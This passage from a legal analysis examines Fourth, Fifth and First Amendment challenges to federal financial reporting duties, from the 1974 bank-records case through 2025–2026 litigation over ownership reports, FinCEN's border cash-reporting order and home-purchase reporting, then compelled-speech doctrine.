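The Court did not decide whether the foreign reporting requirements violated customers' privilege against self-incrimination, because none of the customers who had to file the reports had said that any particular answer would incriminate them. The majority relied on *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), which held that a bootlegger could object to specific questions on a tax return but could not refuse to file one altogether. It reasoned that a customer would likewise have to claim the privilege for a particular item, and Treasury would have to reject the claim, before a court could rule on it (p. 73). The customers cited three 1968 decisions in favor of gamblers and a gun owner. The majority replied that the defendants in those cases had claimed the privilege as a defense to specific disclosure requirements (p. 75).

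Prosecutions soon provided the facts that were missing in 1974. In March 1975, customs inspectors in Vermont searched the suitcase of Delia San Juan, a passenger on a bus from Canada, and found two paper packages. She told them the packages contained books, but the inspectors found about $77,500 in cash inside, and she refused to fill out the form.

Coffrin (1975), in *United States v. San Juan*, treated the Fourth Amendment question as settled by the 1974 decision but the First and Fifth Amendment questions as open. In Reason's *Money* (1976), the columnist Davis Keeler mistakenly wrote that the Supreme Court had not addressed the foreign reporting requirements, which it had upheld under the Fourth Amendment.

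The government argued that San Juan could not claim the privilege because of the required-records doctrine. Under this doctrine, from *Shapiro*, the privilege does not cover records that the law requires for regulatory purposes, that people ordinarily keep, and that have some public character. Coffrin found that the border reports met none of these conditions, in part because Congress's purposes had been "fundamentally prosecutorial", but he still upheld the duty after weighing the government's interest against San Juan's. The border was the decisive factor, as it had been for the Supreme Court. He also thought the risk of incrimination fairly low because most travelers with more than $5,000 were innocent, the form asked neutral questions, and people could avoid reporting by carrying less on each trip. Federal law now forbids splitting up money to avoid the report, which weakens the last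 reason.

Coffrin quickly rejected the First Amendment claim. The form required San Juan to say whether she was carrying the money for someone else, and if so for whom, but not to disclose her beliefs or memberships. His ruling therefore does not resolve the ACLU's claim, which concerned disclosures that would reveal an organization's supporters.

An appeals court later reversed on other grounds, but it upheld the border reports in 1979. Moore (1979) wrote the opinion in *United States v. Dichne*, the case of a broker who had taken a $375,000 check out of the country without reporting it. The Supreme Court had struck down registration duties for gamblers, marijuana dealers and members of the Communist Party because complying came close to confessing to a crime. Moore reasoned that the border reports were different because moving money across a border is legal and most people who do it have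 committed no related crime. He also saw purposes in the Act beyond criminal enforcement, including tax collection and statistics for economic policy. He and Coffrin disagreed about how far the Act was a tool for prosecutors but reached the same result, which suggests that a criminal purpose alone does not invalidate a reporting duty.

Courts had less difficulty with the domestic reports. Maria Camarena was convicted on 58 counts of splitting up cash transactions that totaled $545,900 over twelve months. In *United States v. Camarena* (1992), the Fifth Circuit adopted the reasoning of three other appeals courts and rejected her claim. The trial court had reasoned that banks, not customers, file the reports, and that the contents do not necessarily implicate anyone in a crime. The first reason would apply equally to a SAR, but the second would be weaker because a bank files a SAR when it suspects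 a crime.

The privilege is a more natural defense for people with foreign accounts, who must keep certain records themselves. In the Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoena Dated February 2, 2012*, an account holder refused to hand over such records. The district court applied the required-records doctrine, and the appeals court affirmed in 2013. Appeals courts have thus mostly settled the self-incrimination question, though for different reasons depending on the duty.

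### The dissents

Douglas objected to how much a bank's files reveal. He wrote that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", because an investigator can use them to identify the person's doctors, political allies, religion and reading. He argued that if usefulness to investigators were enough, the government would also want records from bookstores, hardware stores and drugstores (pp. 84–85). He also thought the Court would strike down without hesitation a law that made telephone companies record every call and give the recordings to any federal agency that asked (pp. 89–90).

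The majority did not respond to these examples, but its reasoning answers the telephone example fairly well. Unlike a bank handling a transaction, a telephone company is not a party to its customers' conversations, and the regulations did not let investigators get bank records simply by asking. Douglas called those records "automatically available" to federal agencies, but that phrase better describes the reports, which Treasury could pass to other agencies on written request.

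The bookstore is harder to distinguish from a bank. Like a bank, it is a party to every transaction, makes money from it and may well keep a record for its own purposes. A court that wanted to protect the store's customers would have to rely on what the records reveal. The majority's contrast between commerce and literature is little help, since a receipt for a book involves both.

Justice William Brennan agreed with Douglas about the records but also objected that Congress had given Treasury too much power. Treasury could require any records and reports it considered highly useful, under threat of criminal penalties, in an area that affected most citizens' basic rights. Brennan thought elected legislators should make decisions of this importance.

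The majority mainly judged the regulations and not the Act, which does not answer Brennan's objection that Congress had delegated too much of its power. Brennan said that if the grant of power is itself at fault, using the power sparingly does not remove the fault (p. 92). The majority acknowledged the "impressive sweep" of Treasury's authority (p. 30), but said that the plaintiffs were not disputing Congress's power to legislate on the subject. It did not directly address Brennan's claim about delegation. Douglas agreed with Brennan in substance, and the third dissenter, Justice Thurgood Marshall, generally agreed with both.

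Marshall objected mainly to the majority's distinction between keeping a record and handing it over, which he saw as two steps in a single seizure. He argued that when the government forces a bank to photocopy a customer's checks, it is as responsible as if it had forced someone to break into the customer's home and photocopy them there (pp. 94–95). He also did not believe that legal process protected the files in practice. The government conceded in its brief that banks had let investigators inspect records without a summons, and a Justice Department official had told the Senate in 1972 that the FBI did this "with some degree of frequency" (p. 96).

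Marshall accused the majority of treating customers' claims as "premature until such time as they can be deemed too late" (p. 97). This was not entirely fair, because the majority had rejected the Fourth Amendment claim against recordkeeping on its merits. But he was right about what would happen when investigators sought the records. Miller, the depositor in the 1976 case, objected to subpoenas for records of his accounts at two banks and lost. The legal process was not very demanding. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a court clerk had issued the subpoenas in blank and the prosecutors' office had filled them in.

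Marshall would also have decided the ACLU's claim. He thought that the existence of an accessible list could deter donors as much as actual disclosure, and that the government had shown no need for such a list (pp. 98–99). The majority responded only that this danger was still too remote.

### Powell's concurrence

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, agreed with the majority and accepted that the Court should judge the Act as Treasury had narrowed it. But he warned that a "significant extension" of the domestic reporting requirements would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions" for him (p. 78). He wrote that financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs, and that the Act gave the government access to this information without review by a neutral judge.

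Only Rehnquist, Warren Burger, Potter Stewart and Byron White supported the majority opinion without reservation. Powell and Blackmun joined it but expressed doubts about wider reports, and the other three justices dissented. The 1974 vote therefore does not show that a majority would have upheld a much broader reporting duty.

The concurrence carries less weight as precedent than this count might suggest. Powell and Blackmun joined Rehnquist's opinion in full, so lower courts have to follow it as the opinion of six justices. Powell also did not say what would qualify as a significant extension, or that he would vote to strike one down. But his warning is consistent with the majority's approach, since Rehnquist declined to rule on reports that Treasury had not yet required.

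Powell repeated the reservation in *Miller*, although he ruled against the depositor. In a footnote, he distinguished the narrowly directed subpoenas in that case from a wide-ranging inquiry, at officials' discretion, into people's intimate affairs, and cited his 1974 concurrence. Blackmun joined him again, as did the rest of the 1974 majority.

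## How far can the government widen a reporting duty?

The government can widen a reporting duty considerably, and most limits that courts have recently enforced come from statutes, not the Constitution. Since 2025, one federal appeals court has upheld a law that required millions of companies to report who owned them. Another has blocked an order to report almost every cash transaction at certain businesses near the Mexican border, and district courts have disagreed about required reports on home purchases. Only two judges in these disputes, both on district courts in Texas, found a likely Fourth Amendment violation, and the government appealed both rulings.

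### What customers can claim

*United States v. Miller* (1976) left bank customers little room to press the claims that *Shultz* had not settled in 1974. Officers in Georgia had found an unlicensed whiskey distillery and linked it to Mitch Miller. Federal agents then subpoenaed his bank records, and the banks handed them over without telling him. An appeals court ruled for Miller, accepting that the government could make banks keep the records but not that agents could obtain them this way.

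The Supreme Court reversed 7–2. Justice Powell reasoned that checks and deposit slips were the banks' business records, not Miller's private papers. Miller had voluntarily shown them to bank employees and so took the risk that the bank would pass the information on. The BSA's requirement that banks keep copies did not change this conclusion. Justice Brennan, in dissent, preferred a California ruling that depositors expect privacy in their bank records.

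*Miller* concerned subpoenas in a single investigation, not reports that banks send automatically. But if customers have no protected interest in what they tell a bank, they probably don't gain one when the bank puts the same facts in a report. The main weakness in Powell's reasoning is the claim that customers share this information "voluntarily", since few people can manage without a bank account.

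Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records now generally needs the customer's consent, a subpoena or summons, a search warrant or a formal written request. The agency usually has to notify the customer, though a judge can delay the notice, and the customer can ask a court to block the request. The Act covers individuals and small partnerships but not corporations, and it does not bind state agencies. It also largely exempts grand jury subpoenas, so it would not have helped Miller.

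The Act does not let a bank withhold information that federal law requires it to report. It therefore gives customers some protection when investigators ask for records, but none against CTRs and SARs.

#### Location data and the third-party doctrine

The Supreme Court first refused to apply *Miller* to a large new category of business records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held 5–4 that this was a search, because the records gave a detailed picture of the suspect's life and a phone produces them without any deliberate act by its owner. The majority called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

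*Carpenter* dealt with days or months of data from a phone company. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the next question was whether a few hours of data from a technology company deserved the same protection. The question arose after a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in 2019. Police used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a certain area at a certain time, and Google supplied two hours of data on Okello Chatrie's movements. The full appeals court split 7–7 on whether this was a search, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

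The Supreme Court held by 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that it was. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six justices in the majority, concluded that the third-party doctrine did not defeat Chatrie's claim, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). People do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", she wrote (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) notes.

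*Chatrie* helps bank customers in one respect, because Chatrie kept his Fourth Amendment protection even though he had opted in to Google's location history. A customer could argue that opening a bank account is as ordinary as using a phone. But the holding concerns records of where a phone has been, and a person who shows identification to a teller knows what the bank is learning. Lower courts also have to follow *Miller* until the Supreme Court overrules it. After *Carpenter*, the Fifth Circuit applied *Miller* to a cryptocurrency exchange's records in *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020). A customer who challenged cash reports today would probably lose in the lower courts and have to ask the Supreme Court to narrow *Miller*.

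### Ownership reports from ordinary companies

Because customers have so little protection, the recent cases have mainly concerned the rights of the businesses that file reports. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, imposed a reporting duty on the widest group. Congress found that people form more than two million corporations and limited liability companies each year, mostly in states that do not ask who owns them.

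The Act required each covered company to give FinCEN the name, date of birth, address and identification details of anyone who exercised substantial control over it, controlled at least 25 percent of its ownership interests, or had filed the papers to create it. Companies had to report changes within 30 days. Banks, nonprofits and many other organizations were exempt. Companies with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales were also exempt, so the duty fell mostly on small firms.

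Isaac Winkles, a real-estate manager who co-owned two companies, and a business association with more than 65,000 members challenged the Act. A district court in Alabama ruled that Congress had no power to pass it. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* on December 16, 2025. The three judges held that the Act regulates how companies do business after they are created, not their creation, and that Congress could rationally conclude that companies' anonymous dealings, taken together, affect interstate commerce.

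The plaintiffs also argued that the reports were searches without suspicion, carried out for ordinary law enforcement. The Eleventh Circuit relied heavily on *Shultz* in rejecting this facial challenge, and gave three reasons for upholding the reports:

- The duty applied uniformly to every company that met the definition, so officials had no discretion to single anyone out.
- The reports were no more detailed than the bank reports that the Supreme Court had upheld in 1974.
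- The Act limited which agencies could see the information, required Treasury to protect it and provided for audits of its use.

The court concluded that the duty met the *Morton Salt* test of authority, definiteness and relevance.

The second reason is the strongest, since a company has to list only a few facts about a few people and seldom needs to update them. The emphasis on uniformity comes more from an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision, *Brock v. Emerson Electric* (1987), than from *Shultz*. The Eleventh Circuit also said the Supreme Court had upheld "the statute", although the 1974 majority took care to rule only on Treasury's regulations and the banks' own rights. The Eleventh Circuit did not separately consider whether the owners named in the reports had rights of their own. It also did not decide whether the Act violated the First or Fifth Amendment, because the plaintiffs had mentioned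 those claims without arguing them.

By the time of the ruling, the duty had almost disappeared, because FinCEN had exempted all domestic companies in March 2025. The remaining rule should reach only about 12,000 foreign entities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*. In autumn 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports. A refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision remains good law in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. If a future administration restored the domestic duty, businesses in those states would struggle to bring another facial Fourth Amendment challenge.

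### The $200 border order

By contrast, FinCEN's 2025 border order covered few businesses but almost everything they did. This geographic targeting order applied to money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas. From April 14, 2025, they had to file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction of more than $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Banks in the same ZIP codes kept the normal threshold. A willful violation could bring a civil fine of up to $71,545 per transaction and up to five years in prison.

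FinCEN wanted to find money that Mexican drug cartels were moving in small amounts. It set the reporting threshold at $200 to capture nearly all the transactions that cartels might use. It selected ZIP codes partly by how close they were to the border and how many currency transaction reports businesses there already filed per resident.

Earlier GTOs were narrower or followed specific investigations. A 1991 order set a $100 threshold for a single money transmitter in Houston, after an informant found evidence of wrongdoing there. In 1996 FinCEN required money transmitters in the New York area to report cash transfers of $750 or more to Colombia and the Dominican Republic, citing prosecutions of several firms. A 2014 order covered cash receipts of at least $3,000 in the Los Angeles Fashion District, where agents had just seized more than $90 million.

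#### The Fourth Amendment ruling in Texas

In *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* (2025), a trade association and several of its members sued in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in San Antonio. Judge Fred Biery granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while a case continues. To get one, a plaintiff has to show that it will probably win, so Biery's conclusions are predictions rather than final rulings.

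The government argued that *Shultz* had already rejected nearly identical claims. Biery distinguished *Shultz* because it involved a uniform national rule, while the border order singled out certain businesses in certain places. He also noted that the 1974 majority had called the reports reasonable because they covered only "abnormally large transactions" (p. 67), while the order's $200 threshold covered most of what these businesses did. Biery thought the order might be the kind of sweeping demand that could exceed an agency's power under *Morton Salt*.

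He also considered the burden. One business expected its monthly CTRs to rise from 10 to 3,288, and another expected a rise from 5 to 6,000. FinCEN's own estimate for filers like these was about 24 minutes per report. At that rate, 3,288 reports would take more than 1,300 hours a month. (Biery wrote that 1,000 reports would take 40 hours, but the correct figure is 400, which makes his point stronger.)

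The threshold is the best reason for distinguishing *Shultz*, because the Supreme Court relied on the size of the transactions and Powell's concurrence warned against a significant extension. Uniformity is a weaker reason, because the 1974 majority did not base its holding on uniformity and the order treated all money services businesses in the chosen ZIP codes alike. Still, Biery and the Eleventh Circuit both gave weight to uniformity, though they reached opposite results.

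Biery's treatment of customers is the weakest part of the ruling. He read *Miller* together with *Carpenter* and declined to apply *Miller* to everyday transactions of $200. But *Carpenter* had left *Miller* in place, and a $200 transfer reveals no more about a customer than a $12,000 one. Only a long series of small reports would reveal someone's habits, and Biery did not develop that argument. The Court in *Shultz* also refused to let banks assert their customers' rights, and Biery's discussion of the Fourth Amendment does not explain why these businesses could.

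The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas also found that the order probably violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal law on how agencies make and justify their decisions. FinCEN had not gone through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's responses. It had also failed to justify the threshold or address the harm to lawful businesses. According to one of FinCEN's own sources, a cartel would need about 2,564 transfers of average size to move $1 million. The court did not decide two other claims: that the order exceeded FinCEN's statutory authority, and that Congress had delegated too much power.

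A second Texas judge, Leon Schydlower in El Paso, at first blocked the order for two other businesses solely on the ground that FinCEN had probably acted arbitrarily. One of them had filed about 1,600 reports in a month, compared with 123 in the whole previous year. In October 2025 he adopted Biery's reasoning, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, so his later decision adds little independent support for the Fourth Amendment ruling.

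#### The Ninth Circuit's narrower ruling

Esperanza Gomez Escobar owns Novedades y Servicios, a small shop in San Diego that cashes checks, transfers money and sells money orders. The shop had never handled a cash transaction over $10,000, so it had never filed a CTR. The border order applied to at least 99 percent of its transactions. She and the shop sued under the APA and the Fourth Amendment. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction covering the businesses subject to the order in the Southern District of California.

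The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction 2–1 in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* on July 13, 2026. Like the district judge, the majority declined to consider the Fourth Amendment because it could decide the case without doing so. It found that Novedades would probably win on three other grounds.

The main issue was the meaning of "order". Congress lets Treasury set general thresholds for currency transaction reports by regulation. A separate 1988 provision lets it add duties for businesses in a particular area by "order". In administrative law, an order normally resolves a matter involving specific parties, while a rule sets policy for a whole class. Judge Lucy Koh concluded that the border order was really a rule because it covered unnamed businesses in an area with more than a million people, rested on general facts about cartels and settled a question of policy. The government answered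 that the order applied only to certain ZIP codes for 180 days, but rules can also be limited in place and time. If FinCEN could turn any rule into an order by relabeling it, it would have little need for its power to make regulations.

FinCEN therefore should have used notice and comment, because agencies generally have to do so when they make rules and Congress had not exempted it.

The third ground was the cost of compliance, which an agency must consider and the published order did not mention. The government relied on an internal memo dated "March XX" that still showed edits and had blank spaces for officials' approvals. Its lawyer could not tell the district judge what the "XX" meant or whether anyone had issued the memo. The majority therefore refused to accept the memo as evidence that FinCEN had considered cost.

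#### The evidence of harm, and the dissent

The best-known figure in the case is the complaint's estimate that Novedades, which usually had one person on duty, would have needed 14.8 to 17.26 extra hours a day to file its reports. The estimate assumed 25 minutes per report, which is close to FinCEN's figure and well below the 40 minutes printed on the form.

The estimate may be too low for a shop without filing software. It implies 36 to 41 reports a day at 25 minutes each, and the Ninth Circuit says Novedades based it on the checks it expected to cash. Including money transfers and money orders, the shop handled 2,200 to 2,500 transactions a month, or roughly 73 to 83 a day. Its lawyers seem to have used this larger number elsewhere, when they argued that the paperwork would take almost five hours a day even with software that cut each report to four minutes. Filing that many reports by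 hand would take more than 30 hours of work a day. Either way, Escobar could not have complied without more staff or software.

The order was in force in San Diego for only about a week. Escobar estimated that 50 to 60 percent of the customers she explained it to left without completing a transaction. Some feared that the government would put them on a list of criminals. A similar shop outside the targeted area was a five-minute drive away.

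Judge Kenneth Lee dissented because he did not think Novedades had shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later compensate for. The shop had supplied no figures for its revenue, profits or the cost of another employee, so he could not tell whether the order would close it or merely make it less profitable. He pointed out that an El Paso business had found suitable software for up to $3,700 a month. He also noted that the 50 to 60 percent figure covered only customers who had received an explanation.

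Lee was right that the financial evidence was thin. The majority replied that courts grant preliminary injunctions on less complete evidence than a trial requires, and that the government had conceded the harm went "beyond any speculation". The disagreement has little bearing on how far FinCEN can widen a reporting duty, because Lee accepted that the plaintiffs "may well prevail on the merits".

Papers, Please! (2026), a site that campaigns against identification requirements, criticized the California courts for ignoring the rights of customers. The criticism is a little unfair, since the plaintiffs were a business and its owner. But the gap it identifies is real, because customers bear much of the loss of privacy and have less reason than a business to pay for a lawsuit.

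#### Where the order stands

The $200 order expired in September 2025. FinCEN replaced it with orders that raised the threshold to $1,000 and covered more places, but exempted businesses protected by an injunction. The Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) points out that the September 2026 order for Texas and New Mexico leaves out California and Arizona, which are both in the Ninth Circuit. The institute represents the businesses in these cases. The higher threshold reduces the paperwork but does not answer the objection that FinCEN's order is really a rule.

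The Fifth Circuit heard the government's appeal in the San Antonio case on November 3, 2025 (Tan, *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, 2025). The judges seemed inclined to keep the order blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025), and Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested that the choice of ZIP codes was "random". That concern fits the APA claim at least as well as the constitutional one. The court had not ruled by early September 2026. It could affirm the injunction on APA grounds alone, as the Ninth Circuit did, without reviewing Biery's reading of the Fourth Amendment.

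### Reports on home purchases

FinCEN's 2024 real-estate rule went through notice and comment, so challengers had to object on other grounds. With a few exceptions, the rule covered transfers of homes at any price to companies or trusts when the buyer did not use a loan. Lenders already have to watch for money laundering, but a cash purchase involves no lender, so the rule made title companies and others involved in the sale report the transfer and the people behind the company or trust.

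Fidelity National Financial and its title insurance company challenged the rule in Florida and lost. Judge Wendy Berger held that the BSA authorized the rule and rejected the companies' Fourth Amendment claim. *Shultz* supports her Fourth Amendment ruling. A title company takes part in the sale and earns money from it, much as a bank does with a cash deposit, and the rule specified which transactions it covered. The comparison is less exact because the rule had no minimum price, and the 1974 majority had emphasized large sums. But home sales are far less frequent than $200 money transfers, so the rule did not come close to covering all of a firm's daily business.

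In *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas reached the opposite conclusion about the statute. On March 19, 2026, the court vacated the rule, canceling it for everyone and not just for the company that sued. Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* calls this ruling the most consequential in a series of conflicting decisions.

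The dispute concerned two provisions of the BSA. One allows FinCEN to require reports of "suspicious" transactions. The Texas court found FinCEN had not explained why every home purchase of this type was suspicious, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*. The other allows Treasury to make businesses maintain procedures against money laundering. The court thought FinCEN's reading of it "smuggles expansive reporting authority into a provision that is focused on procedures".

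The court's first point is persuasive. Many people buy homes through trusts for ordinary family reasons, and if a whole category can count as suspicious because some criminals use it, the word "suspicious" hardly limits FinCEN. The second point is more debatable, because the provision on procedures expressly mentions collecting and reporting information. The government can argue that Congress meant this language to authorize some reports by itself. The court's answer depends on reading the language as a supporting detail rather than a separate power.

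Both cases are on appeal, Fidelity's in the Eleventh Circuit and *Flowers* in the Fifth, where FinCEN filed its appeal on May 11, 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the companies in Fidelity's case in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent*, as do groups for small businesses and home builders. A government win in the Florida case alone would not bring the rule back into force, because the Texas court canceled it for everyone.

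### What the government can do after each kind of loss

These rulings limit the government to very different degrees, depending on the ground for each loss.

| Case | Constitutional ruling | Ruling on statute or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| *National Small Business United* (ownership reports) | Government won on the commerce power and the Fourth Amendment | None |
| *Texas Association* (border order) | Likely Fourth Amendment violation | Likely failures on notice and comment and on justifying the order; authority left undecided |
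| *Novedades* (border order) | Not reached | Likely failures on authority, notice and comment, and cost |
| *Fidelity* (home purchases) | Government won on the Fourth Amendment | Government won on authority |
| *Flowers* (home purchases) | Not the ground of decision | FinCEN exceeded its authority |

An agency's failure to consider cost is usually the easiest defect to correct. The agency has to examine the burden and explain why the benefits justify it, but it can still impose a large burden if its reasons are sound. Notice and comment takes longer and lets businesses put their objections on record. It also makes secrecy impossible, which matters for geographic targeting orders (GTOs) because Congress expected most of them to be confidential so that criminals would not move to another area.

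A loss on statutory authority is more serious, but its effect depends on the agency's other powers. The Ninth Circuit's ruling blocks only one way of lowering the cash threshold, because FinCEN could still try to do so through its general power to make CTR regulations. If the Fifth Circuit upholds *Flowers*, FinCEN may have no other way to require the same real-estate reports and would probably need a new law from Congress.

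Only a constitutional ruling would bind Congress as well. If FinCEN proposed a $200 threshold as a regulation, took comments, studied the cost and adopted it nationwide, it would remove every objection the Ninth Circuit accepted, along with the uniformity objection from Texas. A court would then have to decide whether the 1974 approval of reports on "abnormally large" transactions extends to reports on almost all transactions.

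The government could rely on *Miller* against the customers and on the lenient *Morton Salt* test against the businesses. The businesses could argue that a demand for reports on nearly every transaction is too sweeping to be reasonable and could force small firms to close. They would have a real chance of winning, but mainly because of the number of reports each firm would have to file. Judging by the Eleventh Circuit's decision, a duty to file a short, infrequent report would probably survive even if it covered millions of firms.

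## Is a report that the government demands compelled speech?

Courts disagree about when a mandatory report counts as compelled speech, but they have usually upheld requirements to give an agency plain facts. The Eighth and D.C. Circuits treat such requirements as ordinary regulation. The Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to two California laws that required internet companies to give opinions on contested subjects. The Supreme Court has protected donor lists, even though they contain only facts. It did not address compelled speech in *Shultz* and has not settled which level of scrutiny applies to routine business reports.

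### Two views of a mandatory report

Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, compared the two main views while deciding a Ninth Circuit case about drug prices. Oregon, which was defending its law, argued that most reports are ordinary regulation:

1. The ban on compelled speech protects people from having to spread a message they reject. The Supreme Court applied it to schoolchildren who had to salute the flag and to drivers who had to display a state motto on their license plates.
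2. A firm that gives facts to an agency does not endorse any message.
3. The government therefore needs only a reasonable justification, unless the report has to contain a political or ideological statement.

The drug companies argued that every mandatory report is compelled speech:

1. The right to stay silent covers facts as well as beliefs.
2. A law that specifies what a report must contain dictates the content of speech, and courts presume that such laws are invalid.
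3. Strict scrutiny therefore applies unless the report is commercial speech, a category that covers advertising and other speech closely tied to a sale and that gets less protection.

The companies' compelled-speech argument is stronger when the government demands opinions. A company must then adopt a position as its own, and the report is less likely to qualify for the lenient rules on factual commercial disclosures.

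The two sides disagree from their first premises, and both can cite *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached charities. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the rule down, even though it compelled only a statement of fact. The Court also said the state could require fundraisers to file detailed financial forms and then publish the forms itself. *Riley* undercuts the claim that the First Amendment does not protect against compelled statements of fact, but it also suggests that filing a form is less of a burden than reciting the same facts during a fundraising pitch. However, the Court commented on filing only briefly, and no filing rule was at issue.

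Oregon also pointed out that companies already report executive pay to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chemical use to the Environmental Protection Agency and injuries from medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration. The controlling opinion in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe*, a 2005 First Circuit case, said there were "literally thousands" of similar rules and that they did not need extensive First Amendment analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that opposes many business regulations, replies that mandatory disclosure is still compelled speech. Much of ordinary government would be in doubt if courts applied strict scrutiny to all of these rules, though the number of rules does not prove the group wrong.

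### Reports as ordinary regulation

#### The lawyer's cash form

The leading case for Oregon's view concerned IRS Form 8300, which is very similar to a CTR. Businesses other than banks use it to report cash payments of more than $10,000, including who paid and on whose behalf. In 1990 and 1991, Richard Sindel, a lawyer, received $53,160 in cash for one client and two payments of $10,000 for another. He filed the forms but left out the names. The IRS issued a summons for the missing information, and a district court ordered him to supply it.

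Arnold (1995) wrote the Eighth Circuit's decision in *United States of America v. Richard H. Sindel*. Attorney–client privilege protected the second client, because Sindel could not identify the payments without revealing a confidential communication. The court therefore considered the constitutional claims only for the first client and rejected them. Arnold reasoned that courts had applied the ban on compelled speech only when the government forced someone to spread a political or ideological message. Sindel had to pass on information that a client had given him voluntarily, but he did not have to say anything in public. Arnold also compared the duty to giving evidence in court. He did not name a level of scrutiny, because he concluded that the protection did not apply.

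Arnold's account of the case law was too narrow because it omitted *Riley*, in which the Supreme Court had protected fundraisers from having to state a fact. His distinction between informing an agency and addressing the public is sounder and would lead to the same result.

The case also left open whether the government can require a filer to give an opinion. A 1990 version of the form added a box to check if the payment was a "suspicious transaction", which Sindel left blank. Arnold saw serious problems under the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees the right to a lawyer, if lawyers had to give the government an opinion about their own clients. But the court did not rule on the box because Sindel had used that version only for the client protected by privilege.

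#### The investment manager's holdings

In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit considered a rule that required large investment managers to report each quarter the name, number of shares and market value of every security they controlled. The SEC published these reports unless it granted a manager an exemption. Full Value objected that even asking for an exemption could require it to describe its investment strategy and explain why disclosure would hurt it.

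The court applied a test "akin to the general rational basis test", as Koh recounts, and upheld the duty to report to the SEC. It saw no hidden attempt to suppress unpopular ideas or manipulate public debate. The decision extends *Sindel* slightly, because an exemption request requires some explanation as well as facts. The court did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because it considered that claim premature.

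#### The title insurer's claim

The most recent ruling on this question under the BSA came in Fidelity National Financial's challenge to the rule requiring reports on home purchases. The company's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) put the speech claim last and gave it little more than a page. The company argued that strict scrutiny applied under *Riley* because the rule made it report information it would otherwise keep to itself. It said the commercial speech exception did not apply because filers had to make legal judgments, such as who counted as a beneficial owner. It also argued that the rule would fail any test because FinCEN had not shown that the purchases covered were likely to involve money laundering.

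The government answered that reporting requirements need only pass rational-basis review, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent*. In December 2025, a magistrate judge recommended rejecting the speech claim. Fidelity objected to his other conclusions but did not renew the speech argument. Judge Wendy Berger agreed entirely with the magistrate judge's First Amendment analysis and ruled for the government "without further discussion" in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent* (2026). Her order does not name a level of scrutiny.

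The government won, but the ruling is weak support for its position in other cases because it binds no other court and Berger did not have to answer a contested argument. Fidelity has appealed, but the Eleventh Circuit usually refuses to hear objections that a party did not raise against a magistrate judge's recommendation, so it may decide the case without discussing compelled speech.

Fidelity's argument about legal judgment is also too broad. People who fill out tax returns have to decide who counts as a dependent and which expenses count as business costs. If applying a legal definition turned a report into protected opinion, most tax forms would face strict scrutiny. The claim about poor tailoring is more serious, but it matters only if a court first accepts that the rule needs a strong justification.

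### Donor lists

The donor-list cases show that requiring a purely factual report can still violate the First Amendment. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state demanded the names and addresses of the NAACP's members in Alabama, saying it needed them to determine whether the organization had broken a registration law for out-of-state corporations. The NAACP produced other records but withheld the list, and a state court fined it $100,000 for contempt. The NAACP showed that people known to be members had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Supreme Court called for the "closest scrutiny" and ruled for the NAACP because the names had little to do with whether it had followed the registration law.

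*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) involved a routine filing in which charities had to send California a schedule from their federal tax returns that named their major donors. The state said it would keep the names confidential and use them to detect fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 for all charities, not just those whose donors had received threats.

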